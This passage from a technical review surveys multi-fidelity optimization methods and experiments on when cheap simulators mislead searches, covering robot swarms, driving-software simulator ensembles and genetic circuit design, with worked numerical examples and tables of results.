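Suppose the best plan so far has a known expensive score of 8, and another plan's expensive score is estimated at 7, with a standard deviation of 3. An expensive run would reveal that plan's score exactly and takes 10 units of compute. The score has a 37% chance of being above 8, and the run's expected gain is 0.76, or 0.076 per unit of compute. A cheap run takes 1 unit. If the cheap model's bias also has a standard deviation of 3, the cheap run's expected gain is 0.44, so the algorithm chooses the cheap run. If the bias has a standard deviation of 30, the cheap score is almost useless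 for predicting the expensive score. The cheap run's expected gain falls to about 0.00003, and the algorithm chooses the expensive run.

Poloczek and colleagues tested their method, misoKG, on an inventory problem in which a company decides how much of each of eight items to stock to maximize its expected daily profit. The best possible profit is about 120. Two simulators of the company gave profits that differed by about 6 on average, and by at most 31.8 in 1,000 random plans. The team treated the average of 500 runs of one simulator as the truth, at a cost of 17.1. The algorithm could also average 100 runs of that simulator at a cost of 3.9, or ten runs of the other at a cost of 0.5.

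In 150 steps, misoKG mostly used the cheapest option. It used the 100-run version about ten times and the 500-run version at most once, near the end. On average it found a plan that earned 26.1 more per day than the best initial plan, using about 6% of the budget a rival method needed to do as well. In an easier test, the cheap model added a small ripple to a standard test function, and an expensive run used 1,000 times as much of the budget as a cheap one. misoKG typically found an almost optimal plan within ten runs, all on the cheap model.

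### Optimistic tests and cautious choices

During the search, uncertainty about a plan's score under the expensive model is a reason to test the plan, because its score may turn out to be high. Once no more tests will follow, the same uncertainty is a reason for caution, so a rule that suits one stage can do badly at the other.

In the earlier example, the expensive model had been run only on gait A, which scored 7.5. Gait B's expensive score was predicted to be 11.9, with a standard deviation of 3.0. An optimistic rule adds two standard deviations, giving B an upper estimate of 17.9, so the roboticist runs the expensive model on B and finds that it scores only 5. If the budget has run out, the roboticist has to choose without that test. A roboticist who goes by the predicted score alone would choose B. A cautious rule subtracts two standard deviations, giving B a lower estimate of 6.0, which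 is below A's 7.5, so a roboticist following it would choose A.

If the statistical model is right, B had a 93% chance of beating A, so choosing A out of caution probably meant a worse result. Someone who cared only about the average result would have chosen B. But the model's standard deviation came from an assumption about how much the gap varies, and that assumption is most likely to fail for exploits. Caution also makes sense if a bad gait could break the robot.

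A lower estimate is only as reliable as the standard deviation used to compute it. If the roboticist had assumed a standard deviation of 0.5 for δ, B's lower estimate would have been 10.9, and even the cautious rule would have picked B. Accepting only plans that the algorithm has run on the expensive model avoids this problem, because the roboticist would then pick A whatever the assumed standard deviation. However, this rule also discards every good plan that is untested.

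MF-GP-UCB is optimistic during the search, and its regret counts only plans run on the expensive model. misoKG also favors uncertain plans during the search, because evaluating them is more likely to change the final choice. But at the end it returns the plan with the highest estimated value, even if it has never run that plan on the expensive model. This worked well on average in the inventory problem, even though the algorithm rarely used the most expensive option. The rule would be risky if plans could exploit the cheap model's errors, because it ignores uncertainty about the gap.

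Noise makes it harder to choose among tested plans, because it probably inflated the highest observed score. Lu and colleagues therefore measure regret for the plan the algorithm recommends, not for the best plan it tested.

### A misleading cheap model

Multi-fidelity algorithms can do worse than a search that ignores the low-fidelity model. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources* (Mikkola, Martinelli et al., 2023) demonstrated this with the Hartmann function, a standard test problem with six variables. A high-fidelity run returned the function's value and used 1 unit of the budget, while a low-fidelity run used 0.2. The low-fidelity model was a biased form of the Hartmann function in one version and the unrelated Rosenbrock function in the other.

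Mikkola and colleagues compared two versions of an algorithm, one that could use both models and one that could use only the expensive model. The algorithm chooses the run expected to give the most information, per unit of cost, about the expensive model's highest score. Over 100 repetitions, using the biased Hartmann function as the cheap model made the search faster. With the Rosenbrock function as the cheap model, the multi-fidelity version never reached the low regret of the expensive-only version. It kept using the cheap model for a large share of its runs, and Mikkola and colleagues suspect that it took too long to learn that the two functions are unrelated. When they raised the cost of a cheap run to 0.8, the algorithm spent 82% of its budget on the Rosenbrock function.

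Their remedy, rMFBO, can be added to any multi-fidelity algorithm that uses Gaussian processes. It keeps two statistical models. A joint model learns from all the runs and proposes a plan and a fidelity level. An expensive-only model proposes the plan that a search without the cheap model would run next. The algorithm follows the joint proposal only if it meets two conditions:

- For the plan that the expensive-only model proposes, the joint model's standard deviation for the expensive score is at most c₁.
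- The joint proposal offers at least c₂ of expected information per unit of cost.

If either condition fails, the algorithm runs the expensive model on the expensive-only proposal. The first condition limits what the algorithm can lose by skipping that run, which would reveal little if the joint model can already predict the score accurately. When it skips the run, the algorithm gives the predicted score to the expensive-only model as if it had made the run, so that this model can propose something new. Setting c₁ to zero turns the method into an ordinary expensive-only search. The second condition keeps the algorithm from spending its budget on cheap runs that reveal little.

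In its cautious final step, the algorithm considers only plans for which the joint model's standard deviation is at most c₁, and runs the expensive model on the one with the highest predicted value.

With c₁ and c₂ both set to 0.1 and scores scaled from 0 to 1, rMFBO stayed close to the expensive-only search when the cheap model was the Rosenbrock function, and it still benefited from the biased Hartmann function. In a test with three cheap models, two of them useless or not worth their cost, ordinary multi-fidelity algorithms made about 40% of their runs on those two, while rMFBO mostly avoided them. Its protection can also slow the search. When tuning a machine-learning program with a very accurate cheap model, one version of rMFBO fell behind the unprotected algorithm in the second half of the budget.

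Mikkola and colleagues also prove what they call a "no harm" guarantee. If rMFBO gets the budget for one extra expensive run, its regret exceeds that of the expensive-only search by at most

ε × max(T × M × d^(T+1), 2).

Here T is the number of expensive runs the budget allows, and d is the number of variables in a plan. M, which is at least 1, measures how strongly a small change in past data can alter the next choice. The engineer picks ε and a probability q, then sets c₁ = ε / √(−2 log(1 − q)). For example, ε = 0.1 and q = 0.9 give c₁ of about 0.05. The guarantee holds with probability close to q if the scores vary smoothly enough.

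This limit is very loose because T is in the exponent. The Hartmann function has six variables, so even with T = 2 and M = 1, the limit is 2 × 6³ × ε, or 432ε. With ε = 0.1, it allows an extra regret of about 43 on scores that run from 0 to 1. The team acknowledges that the bound is useful only in the first rounds. The proof also assumes that both searches return the best plan they ran on the expensive model, and that the two functions come from a joint Gaussian process with a known covariance function. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the covariance function from data.

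The experiments are better evidence for rMFBO than the theorem is, but most of them used cheap models that were misleading over the whole space of plans. Exploits often come from local faults, which both conditions could miss because they rely on the joint model's own estimates of its uncertainty. If the two models have agreed on every tested gait, the joint model's standard deviation may also be small for an untested gait like B. The algorithm could then keep making cheap runs around B. The final expensive run would reveal B's low score, and the roboticist could fall back on the best gait tested so far, but the algorithm would already have spent its budget on runs around B.

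### Cheap models that are accurate in only some regions

Discarding a low-fidelity model because it is inaccurate on average can waste useful information. *On the Effects of Heterogeneous Errors on Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Zanjani Foumani, Yousefpour and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one high-fidelity model and two low-fidelity ones. One low-fidelity model is close to the high-fidelity model for x below 5, and the other is close for x above 5. An earlier algorithm, which measured similarity over the whole range and discarded models that seemed too different, would have discarded both, although at every x one of them was close to the high-fidelity model.

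The new algorithm keeps every model and tries to estimate each one's uncertainty more accurately. It estimates the noise in each model separately, so noise in a physical experiment doesn't make a noise-free simulation look uncertain. It also penalizes statistical models whose 95% prediction intervals are too wide or miss the data. The penalty is the width of the interval plus 40 times the distance by which an observation falls outside it. If the interval runs from 4 to 6, an observation of 5 gives a penalty of 2, while an observation of 6.5 gives 2 + 40 × 0.5 = 22.

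Zanjani Foumani and colleagues tested both algorithms on a formula for the flow of water through a borehole, with four cheap models. The least accurate of the four was also one of the two most expensive. The earlier algorithm failed to improve on its starting point in 18 of 20 repetitions. The new one came close to the best possible score every time and cost less than a search that used only the expensive model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier algorithm, which would normally have discarded two of the cheap models. The researchers made it keep them so that both algorithms had the same data.

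They also searched 480 perovskite crystals for the one with the lowest binding energy. Both low-fidelity models gave lower energies than the high-fidelity model, which made the crystals look better than they were. The initial low-fidelity runs included crystals from the small group that contained the best one, but the initial high-fidelity runs did not. The new algorithm used these low-fidelity scores to find the best crystal. The earlier algorithm settled on a worse one, partly because it overestimated the uncertainty of the low-fidelity scores and so kept collecting more of them.

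In this method, uncertainty about a plan's score makes the algorithm more likely to run the plan on a cheap model, but not on the expensive one. The acquisition function chooses plans for the expensive model by predicted improvement alone, and the final choice is the best plan that the algorithm has run on that model. This makes the final choice cautious, but the method can miss a plan like D, because it won't run a plan with a low predicted score on the expensive model just because the score is uncertain. The statistical model also uses the same number for every plan to represent how similar two models are. The algorithm can learn where a cheap model is accurate only by running models there.

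### Tuning a controller on a real cart and pole

Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual vs. Real*, used a physical machine as the expensive model. Their plan was a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, and the algorithm tuned two of its parameters. A simulation took about 1 second and a physical experiment took 30 seconds. The score penalized motion away from the upright position and heavy use of the motor, so lower was better.

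The team modelled the real cost as the simulated cost plus an error, with a Gaussian process for each. At every step, the algorithm chose a controller and whether to test it in simulation or on the machine, selecting the test that would most reduce uncertainty per second about which controller was best. It typically began with several simulations, which identified regions of unstable controllers without risking the machine, and then moved to physical experiments.

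The team ran this method ten times and compared it with ten runs of the same kind of search using only physical experiments. The combined search needed 2.7 physical experiments and 11.9 simulations on average, while the physical search needed 3.5 experiments. This saved a modest amount of time, with the combined search taking about 93 seconds in total and the physical search about 105. The controllers differed more, as the combined search always found one that kept the pole up, whereas the physical search failed in four of its ten runs. The final cost was 33% better on average with the combined search, and those four failures must account for part of the difference.

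Before any data arrive, the algorithm's statistical model predicts that every controller is unstable, both in simulation and on the machine. Far from tested controllers, its prediction returns to this pessimistic value instead of to the simulator's score. A similar assumption would have helped with gait B. If the roboticist had given δ an average of −5 instead of zero, B's predicted expensive score after the run on A would have been 7.6 instead of 11.9. But pessimism also lowers the predictions for good untested plans.

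The algorithm returns the controller with the lowest predicted cost, rather than the one with the best lower or upper estimate. But the search cannot stop until the standard deviation of that controller's predicted cost falls below half the initial standard deviation of the simulator's error. Marco and colleagues then tested the chosen controller on the machine.

### When the search cannot use the expensive model

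Some searches never score new plans with the expensive model. Chemists, for example, may search for a molecule using simulations alone and make only the best few candidates in the laboratory afterwards. *Out-Of-The-Loop Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Sutter, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under common statistical models, no amount of cheap data can make up for the missing expensive scores, even if the algorithm knows exactly how the cheap and expensive models correlate.

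The algorithm represents each model's score as a weighted sum of unobserved random functions. If one of these functions affects the expensive score but none of the cheap ones, cheap runs give no information about it, and the algorithm's estimate of it stays at zero. Suppose the part of the expensive score that cheap runs can reveal is 7 for one plan and 8 for another, and the part they can't reveal is 0 for the first and −4 for the second. However many cheap runs it does, the algorithm picks the second plan, which scores 4 when the first would have scored 7, a regret of 3.

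Regret can persist even when nothing is hidden. In one widely used statistical model, all the latent functions have the same covariance function. Without expensive data, the prediction for the expensive model is then a fixed weighted sum of the predictions for the cheap models. With only one cheap model, it is a rescaled version of that model's score. The algorithm therefore picks the cheap model's best plan, or its worst if the correlation is negative. If the best plan is an exploit, the statistics don't reveal this.

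The result about hidden functions does not apply to the independent-bias model of Poloczek and colleagues, because that model assumes that the cheap score is the expensive score plus a bias. If that assumption is wrong, the same problem arises. Even if it is right, an algorithm with one cheap model and no expensive runs can separate the bias from the expensive score only by assuming that they vary differently, for example that the bias changes over shorter distances.

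Sutter and colleagues propose using expensive scores from earlier projects. Their algorithm learns how the expensive and cheap scores were related in similar past tasks. It measures similarity by comparing task descriptions, which can be plain text that a language model converts into numbers. On eight synthetic functions, the methods that used past data had the lowest regret, while trying to predict the missing expensive model without past data did about as well as picking plans at random. The methods with past data also had the lowest regret on three of five more realistic problems, of which three were in chemistry and two in tuning machine-learning programs.

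The independent-bias model did well on the chemistry problems but poorly on the tuning problems and the synthetic functions. An engineer cannot tell which kind of problem they have without scores from the expensive model, and it is also hard to know beforehand whether an old project is similar enough to be useful.

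## Experiments on whether disagreement predicts failure

Penalizing the gap between two models, or treating it as uncertainty, makes sense only if plans on which the models disagree tend to do badly in reality. Researchers have tested this with robot swarms, driving software and genetic circuits. Only the swarm study compared the models with physical trials. The driving studies used another simulator as the reference, and the circuit study used more detailed calculations based on laboratory measurements.

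### Robot swarms

Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies. They direct swarms of e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots, in missions such as gathering on one of two black patches of floor. Automatic design methods produced most of the controllers and people wrote the rest, all for the same simulation model (the design model). The earlier studies had also scored every controller on real robots.

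Ligot and Birattari then scored the controllers in simulation models that had not been used to design them. They call such a model a *pseudo-reality*, because it stands in for reality when a controller is tested outside the model it was designed in. They used two kinds. The first was a model they had picked by hand in earlier work. It runs in the same simulator as the design model but has three times as much noise in the wheel speeds and 18 times as much in the light sensors, and the robots fail to locate their neighbours slightly more often. The second was a model drawn at random for each controller from a range of noise settings. Neither kind is more detailed than the design model, so these are not fidelity levels in the usual sense, but the gap between a controller's scores in two models can be used in the same way.

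They measured the error of a prediction as

((predicted score − real score) / real score)²,

so a prediction of twice the real score has an error of 1. They also took 43,520 pairs of controllers, each pair from a single study, and checked how often a model picked the one that did better on the robots. The regret in the last column is the share of the better controller's real score that is lost by following the model's choice.

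| Model that predicts the real score | Median error | Better controller picked | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design model | 1.0 | 47% | 0.26 |
| Hand-picked second model | 0.26 | 54% | 0.22 |
| Randomly drawn second model | 0.41 | 51% | 0.24 |

The hand-picked model's predictions are typically off by about half of the real score, while the design model's are off by the full real score. Trusting the design model means assuming that a controller will lose nothing on the real robots, which is wrong by e_L. Using the gap to predict the loss is wrong only by the second model's error, e_H, because the gap is e_L − e_H. The smaller errors in the lower rows therefore mean that the gap was informative about the size of the loss. However, the second model was barely better than chance at identifying which of two controllers to build.

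The results differ greatly between design methods:

| Origin of the controllers | Share of controllers | Median error, design model | Hand-picked model | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved neural networks | 49% | almost 26 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Ready-made modules, combined automatically | 38% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Human designers | 13% | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

An error of 26 corresponds to a predicted score about six times the real one. The second model cut that to about twice the real score but made almost no difference to the other two groups' predictions, which were already fairly good. A neural network can produce many more behaviours than a few modules can, which probably gives the search more ways to exploit the simulator.

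This breakdown also helps explain why the second model predicts the size of a drop better than the ranking. Consider three controllers with invented scores:

| Controller | Design model | Second model | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network X | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Network Y | 38 | 19 | 12 |
| Modular Z | 30 | 27 | 25 |

The second model reduces the error for X from 30 points to 10 and the error for Y from 26 to 7. But it halves both scores, so it still incorrectly ranks X above Y. It correctly moves Z from last place to first. A second model that lowers the scores of a whole family of controllers can therefore improve every prediction in that family without improving the order within it.

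The real data show this pattern. When the two controllers came from different families, the hand-picked model chose the better one 67% of the time, against 51% for the design model, and its mean regret fell to 0.16. When both came from the same family, as in about 62% of pairs, the figures were 46% and 45%. Controllers from one family often have similar real scores, and most controllers had only one real run, so luck must have decided many of these comparisons. (Luck alone would not push the figures below 50%. Tied scores might, depending on how the analysis counted them.)

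Ligot and Birattari scored each controller in 30 random models and found almost no correlation between a model's distance from the design model and the quality of its predictions. Taking the median score from 50 random models reduced the error to 0.295, from 0.41 for one random model, but using 100 or 500 brought no further gain. Even the best of these combinations was no more accurate than the single hand-picked model.

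### Why the second model need not be more accurate

Ligot and Birattari also tested whether the hand-picked model is closer to reality, and so whether engineers should design controllers in it from the start. They generated 80 new controllers, half in each model, using one method that evolves neural networks and one that combines modules. They then ran them all on 20 real robots.

| Design method | Average loss on real robots, designed in the original model | Designed in the hand-picked model |
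|---|---|---|
| Evolved neural networks | 81% | 86% |
| Modules | 29% | 25% |

The losses are relative to the score in the model used for the design. Controllers designed in the second model performed no better on the robots, and the evolved networks' scores were as inflated as before. The second model had predicted the original controllers well because they had not been optimized in it, so no search had exploited its errors.

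Earlier experiments had found similar results. In *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, Ligot and Birattari (2018) designed controllers in one simulation model and tested them in another. Scores dropped, and some controllers that had ranked higher in the first model ranked lower in the second. Both effects also occur when controllers are moved from simulation to real robots. In a longer study, *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, they found that scores dropped even when the second model was no more complex than the first, and also when they picked the second model at random.

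This is a reason for engineers to keep one model out of the search altogether. Penalizing the gap between the two models' scores makes the search use both scores, or predictions of them, so it can move towards plans that both models overrate.

A weakness of the swarm results is how Ligot and Birattari chose their favourite model. By trial and error, they found one that reproduced a performance drop others had seen on real robots, with two design methods and two missions. Some of the 1,021 controllers came from the same methods and missions, so part of the test repeated the conditions used to choose the model. They chose the range for the random models in the same way. An engineer with a new robot and no real trials would have had no data for tuning the second model.

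### Driving tests

Engineers who test driving software search for roads on which it fails in simulation. The road is the plan, and it scores highly if the car strays far from its lane. A road is an exploit if the car leaves the lane only because the simulator is wrong. Investigating these false alarms wastes time, so testers would like to know which failures are real.

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) proposed running each test road in two general-purpose simulators, which they call *digital siblings*, and reporting a failure only when both agree. They tested a neural network that steers a car from camera images, using BeamNG, in which the car's body can deform, and Udacity, in which it is rigid. They grouped the roads by number of turns and sharpness of the sharpest bend, calculated the share of failures in each group for each simulator, and multiplied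 the two shares. If the car fails on 80% of a group's roads in one simulator and 50% in the other, the combined figure is 0.4; if it never fails in one of them, the figure is zero.

The study used a third simulator as the ground truth, a *digital twin* built to match a particular real car, here a 1:16-scale electric model. The team tested three neural networks, each with plain simulated images and with images altered to look real. In four of these six cases, the siblings' combined figure correlated better with failures in the twin than either simulator's own figure did. For example, for one network with plain images, the correlation was 0.71 for the siblings, 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity. In the least favourable case, the siblings' correlation was 0.45, lower than either simulator's.

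The advantage disappeared when the team replaced the share of failures with a finer measure, the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane. The siblings' correlation was then lower than the better simulator's in all six cases, though higher than the worse one's. So agreement between simulators may be most useful to a tester who doesn't know which simulator is better.

The method treats every disagreement between the simulators as a false alarm, which is sometimes correct. For example, on roads with three turns and a certain sharpness, the car failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG or the digital twin. But the method also discards real failures that one simulator does not reproduce.

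### Searching for failures on which simulators agree

The siblings search each simulator separately and compare results afterwards, so they can use much of their search budget on roads that cause failures in only one. MultiSim, which Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) introduced in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, runs every road in both simulators during the search. It looks for roads that differ from those already found and on which the car strays far, by similar distances, in both simulators. In this search for failures, MultiSim treats the score (how far the car strays) and the agreement between simulators as separate objectives.

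The team used BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, the simulator that had served as the twin in the earlier study. They searched for failures with each pair of simulators and used the third to check them. For each type of road with failures, they picked three failing roads at random and ran each one five times in the third simulator. They counted a failure as confirmed only if the car failed all five times.

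On average, the judge confirmed 70% of the failures from MultiSim and 65% of those from the digital siblings. The figure for searches in a single simulator was 47%, but those failures had to pass a harder test, because the other two simulators acted as judges and both had to confirm them.

That difference could account for the whole advantage over a single simulator. Suppose each of the two judges independently confirms 69% of the first simulator's failures. About 48% (0.69 × 0.69) are then confirmed by both. If the search has already used one judge as a filter, only the other remains, and it confirms 69%. In this example, agreement between the first two simulators doesn't help predict the third's result, yet the percentages nearly match the published averages. The real results may well be related, but the averages don't show it. The comparison between MultiSim and the siblings is fairer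 because one judge checked each, and the difference there was five percentage points.

The averages also hide large differences between driving networks. When BeamNG and Donkey agreed on a failure, Udacity confirmed it 99% of the time for the network DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT. For a third network, TCP, which also takes a planned path as input, Udacity confirmed only about a quarter of the failures. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, at 80%, but the figure for that pair was only 55% with DAVE-2. So a tester who measures a pair's reliability with one driving system cannot assume it will be the same with another.

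The near-perfect figures may partly reflect how easily the car fails in Udacity, the simulator used as the judge. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car could not steer as sharply there as in the other two simulators. They suggest that this led to many failures in Udacity when it was part of the search and made it look reliable when it was the judge. To decide how much weight to give a confirmation from Udacity, one would need to know how often the car fails there on similar roads that it drives safely in the other simulators.

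A search in the Udacity simulator alone found about as many confirmed failures for DAVE-2 as the best pair of simulators did, but it also produced many more false ones.

### Predicting the disagreement

Running two simulators on every road is slow, so the team also trained a classifier to predict from a road's shape whether BeamNG and Donkey would disagree about it. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on roads from earlier searches. Given one road on which the simulators agree and one on which they disagree, it rates disagreement as more likely on the second 81% to 89% of the time, depending on the driving network. MultiSim then skipped every road with a predicted probability of disagreement above 70%.

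| Driving network | Confirmed failures, without → with classifier | Confirmation rate, without → with classifier |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 23.0 → 25.3 | 98.5% → 92.9% |
| ViT | 15.5 → 15.8 | 98.1% → 97.9% |
| TCP | 4.1 → 8.3 | 25.9% → 44.3% |

Sorokin and colleagues report an average gain of about 38% in confirmed failures. Almost all of the gain comes from TCP, where the number doubled from a low base. The other two networks had little room for improvement, and the differences there are small compared with the variation between runs.

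The predicted disagreements mostly lay between the types of road that the car handled and the types on which it failed, as one would expect from a pass-or-fail test. The test counts a deviation of more than 2.2 metres as a failure, so if the car strays 2.1 metres in one simulator and 2.3 in the other, the verdicts differ although the deviations are only 0.2 metres apart. Many of these disagreements are close calls that don't indicate a fault in either simulator, but others do look like faults. For example, in BeamNG the DAVE-2 car sometimes crossed into the left lane on a short stretch of road before a left turn, while in Donkey it stayed in its lane on the same road.

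A newer study, *SimFusion* (2026), pairs low-fidelity simulators with high-fidelity ones and tests two complete driving systems. It compares the simulators' values for how close the car comes to other objects, and finds that they differ less in scenarios that fail in both simulators than in scenarios that pass in both. This may support treating agreement as a sign of a real failure, but part of the agreement is built into the measure, because a crash brings the distance close to zero in any simulator.

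None of these experiments confirmed the failures on a road. The best evidence connecting them to hardware is an earlier finding that a driving network's steering angles in the Donkey twin were statistically indistinguishable from those on the real model car. Similar steering on average doesn't guarantee that the car fails in the same places. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared four kinds of test, from pure simulation to a small physical car among real obstacles, and identified conditions under which failures in one kind of test do not carry over to another.

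### Genetic circuits

Nobody can try every plan for robots or roads, so the exact gap between a cheap model's top-ranked plan and the best one is unknown. Flynn avoided this problem by choosing sets of genetic circuit designs small enough to score completely. A genetic circuit is a group of genes that makes a cell carry out a logical operation, such as producing a protein only when two chemicals are present. It is built from parts called gates. Flynn used five published libraries of 6 to 20 gates each and scored every way of choosing three or four gates for two different wirings, a total of 21,362 designs.

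The low-compute simulator predicts the average behaviour of the cells and scores how far apart a circuit's "on" and "off" outputs are. Flynn compared it with more detailed calculations of how cleanly individual cells switch, how much the circuit slows the cells' growth, and how fast it responds. These calculations, which served as the ground truth, combine laboratory measurements of single gates, but nobody built the complete circuits to check them.

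*Fidelity regret* is how much worse the low-fidelity simulator's top-ranked design scores than the best design in the detailed calculation. Flynn divides this gap by the difference between the best and worst detailed scores. If the detailed scores run from 2 to 10 and the simulator's top-ranked design gets 7, the regret is (10 − 7) / (10 − 2) = 0.375.

The average regret over 72 combinations of library, circuit and detailed score was 0.369. The regret was at least 0.5 in 25 of them and zero in only six. Picking a design at random gives an expected regret of about 0.54, so the low-compute simulator was better than random choice, but often not by much.

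These figures are exact only for the designs that Flynn listed. The list includes each set of gates once, in a fixed order, although order can affect how a circuit works. When Flynn scored every order in eight cases, the regret stayed above zero in all of them but changed by 0.27 on average. The most extreme case fell from 0.999 to 0.123. Dividing by the range can also make a small loss look large. One circuit with a regret of 0.87 responds only about 22% more slowly than the best one.

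### Gaps between models that measure different things

The regret depended heavily on which detailed score was treated as the truth. In the yeast library it averaged 0.113 for clean switching and 0.801 for the burden on growth. The simpler simulator doesn't model growth, and across the five libraries its ranking of the gates had almost no correlation with their burden. The circuits it ranked highest typically had a lower burden than only about 55% of designs, compared with 50% for a random pick.

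A gap of this kind is not purely model error. Suppose the cheap model estimates one property, with true value R₁, and the expensive model estimates another, with true value R₂. The gap is then

L − H = (R₁ − R₂) + (e_L − e_H).

Even if both models are perfect, the gap is R₁ − R₂. If a circuit switches well but slows growth, the engineer has optimized the wrong property, or only one of two that matter, rather than exploited a faulty simulator. The results for switching are closer to a test of model error, because both models measure the separation between "on" and "off", although the detailed one also accounts for variation between cells. The median regret was about 0.2 for switching, compared with 0.47 for growth.

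### Does more optimization make it worse?

Flynn had language models propose circuits, see the cheap simulator's scores and revise them. Over five rounds, average regret rose from 0.60 to 0.74. When the models instead proposed a batch of circuits without seeing any scores, and Flynn used the cheap simulator to pick the best, regret did not rise consistently with batch size. Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger of two models from late 2025, found the exact circuit that the cheap simulator rated best in 86% of runs, compared with 60% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus also had slightly higher regret than Haiku.

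A rise in regret could be a side effect of optimization itself. To check, Flynn took one circuit type in the yeast library and evaluated the same proposals, with the same selections by the cheap simulator, on two detailed scores. One score was the growth burden. The other measured the separation between "on" and "off", and the design that the cheap simulator ranks highest happens to be the best on that score.

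| Detailed score | Regret of the cheap simulator's favourite | Regret with least optimization | Regret with most optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth burden | 0.771 | 0.558 | 0.674 |
| Separation of on and off | 0 | 0.313 | 0.199 |

In both cases, more optimization brought the search closer to the design that the cheap simulator scored highest. This raised regret where that design was bad and lowered it where it was good. The proposals and choices were identical, so only the mismatch between the cheap and detailed scores can explain the difference. This is good evidence for the basic account of exploits, but it comes from a single circuit type, and one of the two scores measures a property that the cheap simulator ignores.

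### Can the gap be predicted, and does uncertainty help?

Flynn's predictions of the switching gap were poor on the designs that optimizers returned, though that test covered only 4 to 31 different designs per library. Flynn also added the predicted growth gap to the cheap score and ran optimizers on the result, giving every method the same amount of computing. In the yeast library, the correction recovered 77% of the loss that the design the cheap simulator ranked best would have caused. The uncorrected score recovered 1%, and optimizing the detailed growth score directly recovered 94%. In a library for the bacterium *E. coli*, the corrected score still led to worse designs than the one the cheap simulator ranked best, though they were better than those found without the correction.

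The comparison was impossible for switching because collecting the 64 detailed scores needed to fit the correction would have used twice the computation budget. One detailed score takes as much computation as 67 less detailed ones.

Another approach is to run many slightly different versions of the fast simulator and distrust designs on which they disagree, but this worked badly in Flynn's tests. Flynn varied the simulator's fitted parameters and compared the spread of each design's scores with its shortfall in the detailed calculation. The typical rank correlation had a magnitude of only 0.094, and it exceeded 0.3 in 4 of 28 cases. Of 608 attempts to use the spread to choose a design more cautiously, 61 reduced the regret, 137 increased it and 410 left it unchanged. In the largest library, the cautious rules always chose the same design as the ordinary rule.

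The likely reason is that all the versions use the same equations. Changing the parameters captures uncertainty about the simulator's inputs, but not the effects it leaves out. Singh's learned quadruped simulator did better in one respect, because the spread of its predictions ranked the errors well.

Flynn also ran four algorithms that estimate the cheap simulator's bias as they search, including MF-GP-UCB and an approximate version of rMFBO. Their bias estimates correlated at most weakly with the exact regret, with no correlation above 0.29 in absolute value. Each comparison had only 16 to 20 cases, so the experiment could have missed a moderate correlation.

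### Re-scoring the best designs

Flynn tested disagreement as a warning most directly with an alarm that ran during the search. From time to time, Flynn sampled the designs that the fast simulator currently ranked highest, ran the detailed calculation on them, and raised the alarm if the two rankings differed too much. At its best settings, the alarm caught between 14% and 68% of the problem cases, depending on the library and the detailed score, with false alarms in at most 20% of the others. Acting on the alarm reduced regret in seven of nine settings. In the other two, using those detailed runs for optimization would have worked better. Flynn tuned the alarm on the same data used to test it, so it would probably do somewhat worse on a new library.

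A simpler rule did very well. It spends 34% of the budget on running the detailed calculation on the cheap simulator's top designs, then takes the one with the best detailed score. Flynn compared it with two alternatives in 360 cases, measuring how much regret each left above the lowest achievable in that case:

| Rule | Average excess regret |
|---|---|
| Take the cheap simulator's favourite | 0.305 |
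| Use only the detailed calculation | 0.034 |
| Re-score the cheap simulator's top designs | 0.016 |

Re-scoring beat the cheap simulator alone in 330 of the 360 cases. Against the detailed calculation alone, it won 161 times, tied 37 and lost 162, so its average was better because its losses were smaller, not because it won more often. Flynn chose the 34% figure using these same cases.

A more elaborate rule first measures how well the two rankings agree on a sample of designs. The result determines whether to re-score, use only the detailed calculation or rely on the faster simulator. The average regret was almost the same, at 0.017, but in 63 cases a larger sample led to the wrong choice. Rankings that agree across many designs can still disagree about the top few. The check was also misleading when Flynn measured agreement on switching and then chose designs for low growth burden, which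 increased regret by up to 0.355.

Re-scoring needs no estimate of the gap and no threshold for suspicion. It replaces the fast simulator's score with the detailed one where the search is most likely to have found an exploit. It still can't find a good design that the fast simulator ranks too low to be re-scored. Flynn found a related problem when estimating the regret from only the fast simulator's top designs. The estimates were too low because those designs often didn't include the best one according to the detailed calculation.

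## Errors that both models share

Running the expensive model on the cheap model's top plans removes most of the ones that only the cheap model overrates. It does not remove plan C, the gait that drains the battery, because both models overrate it. How often both models overrate the same plan depends on how much they have in common.

### How models come to share errors

Cheap and expensive models probably share errors most often because both leave out the same physics. mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, a page in the manual of a statistics program, lists several reasons why every simulator differs from reality. Modelers leave out some processes because they are too complicated and others because nobody knows about them. The simulator may work at a different scale from the real system, it solves its equations approximately, and its starting conditions and outside forces are uncertain. A finer mesh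 improves only the solution of the equations. The other faults remain if the same team builds both models from the same description of the system.

Different teams can also make the same approximation. *CLASH* (2026) describes two standard ways of simplifying contact. One simplifies the rule that limits friction, which can make the friction force point in slightly the wrong direction. The other softens the contact, so objects sink a little into each other. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that when a robot has to push a part into a tight hole, soft contact can let the part slide in where a real one would jam. Two physics programs with soft contact could both give that motion a high score.

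A shorter time step may not expose an error that both models share. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), MuJoCo and a contact solver in Drake, another physics program, belong to the same family of approximations. In Drake, a sliding object can glide slightly above the surface it should be touching, and the gap does not vanish as the time step shrinks.

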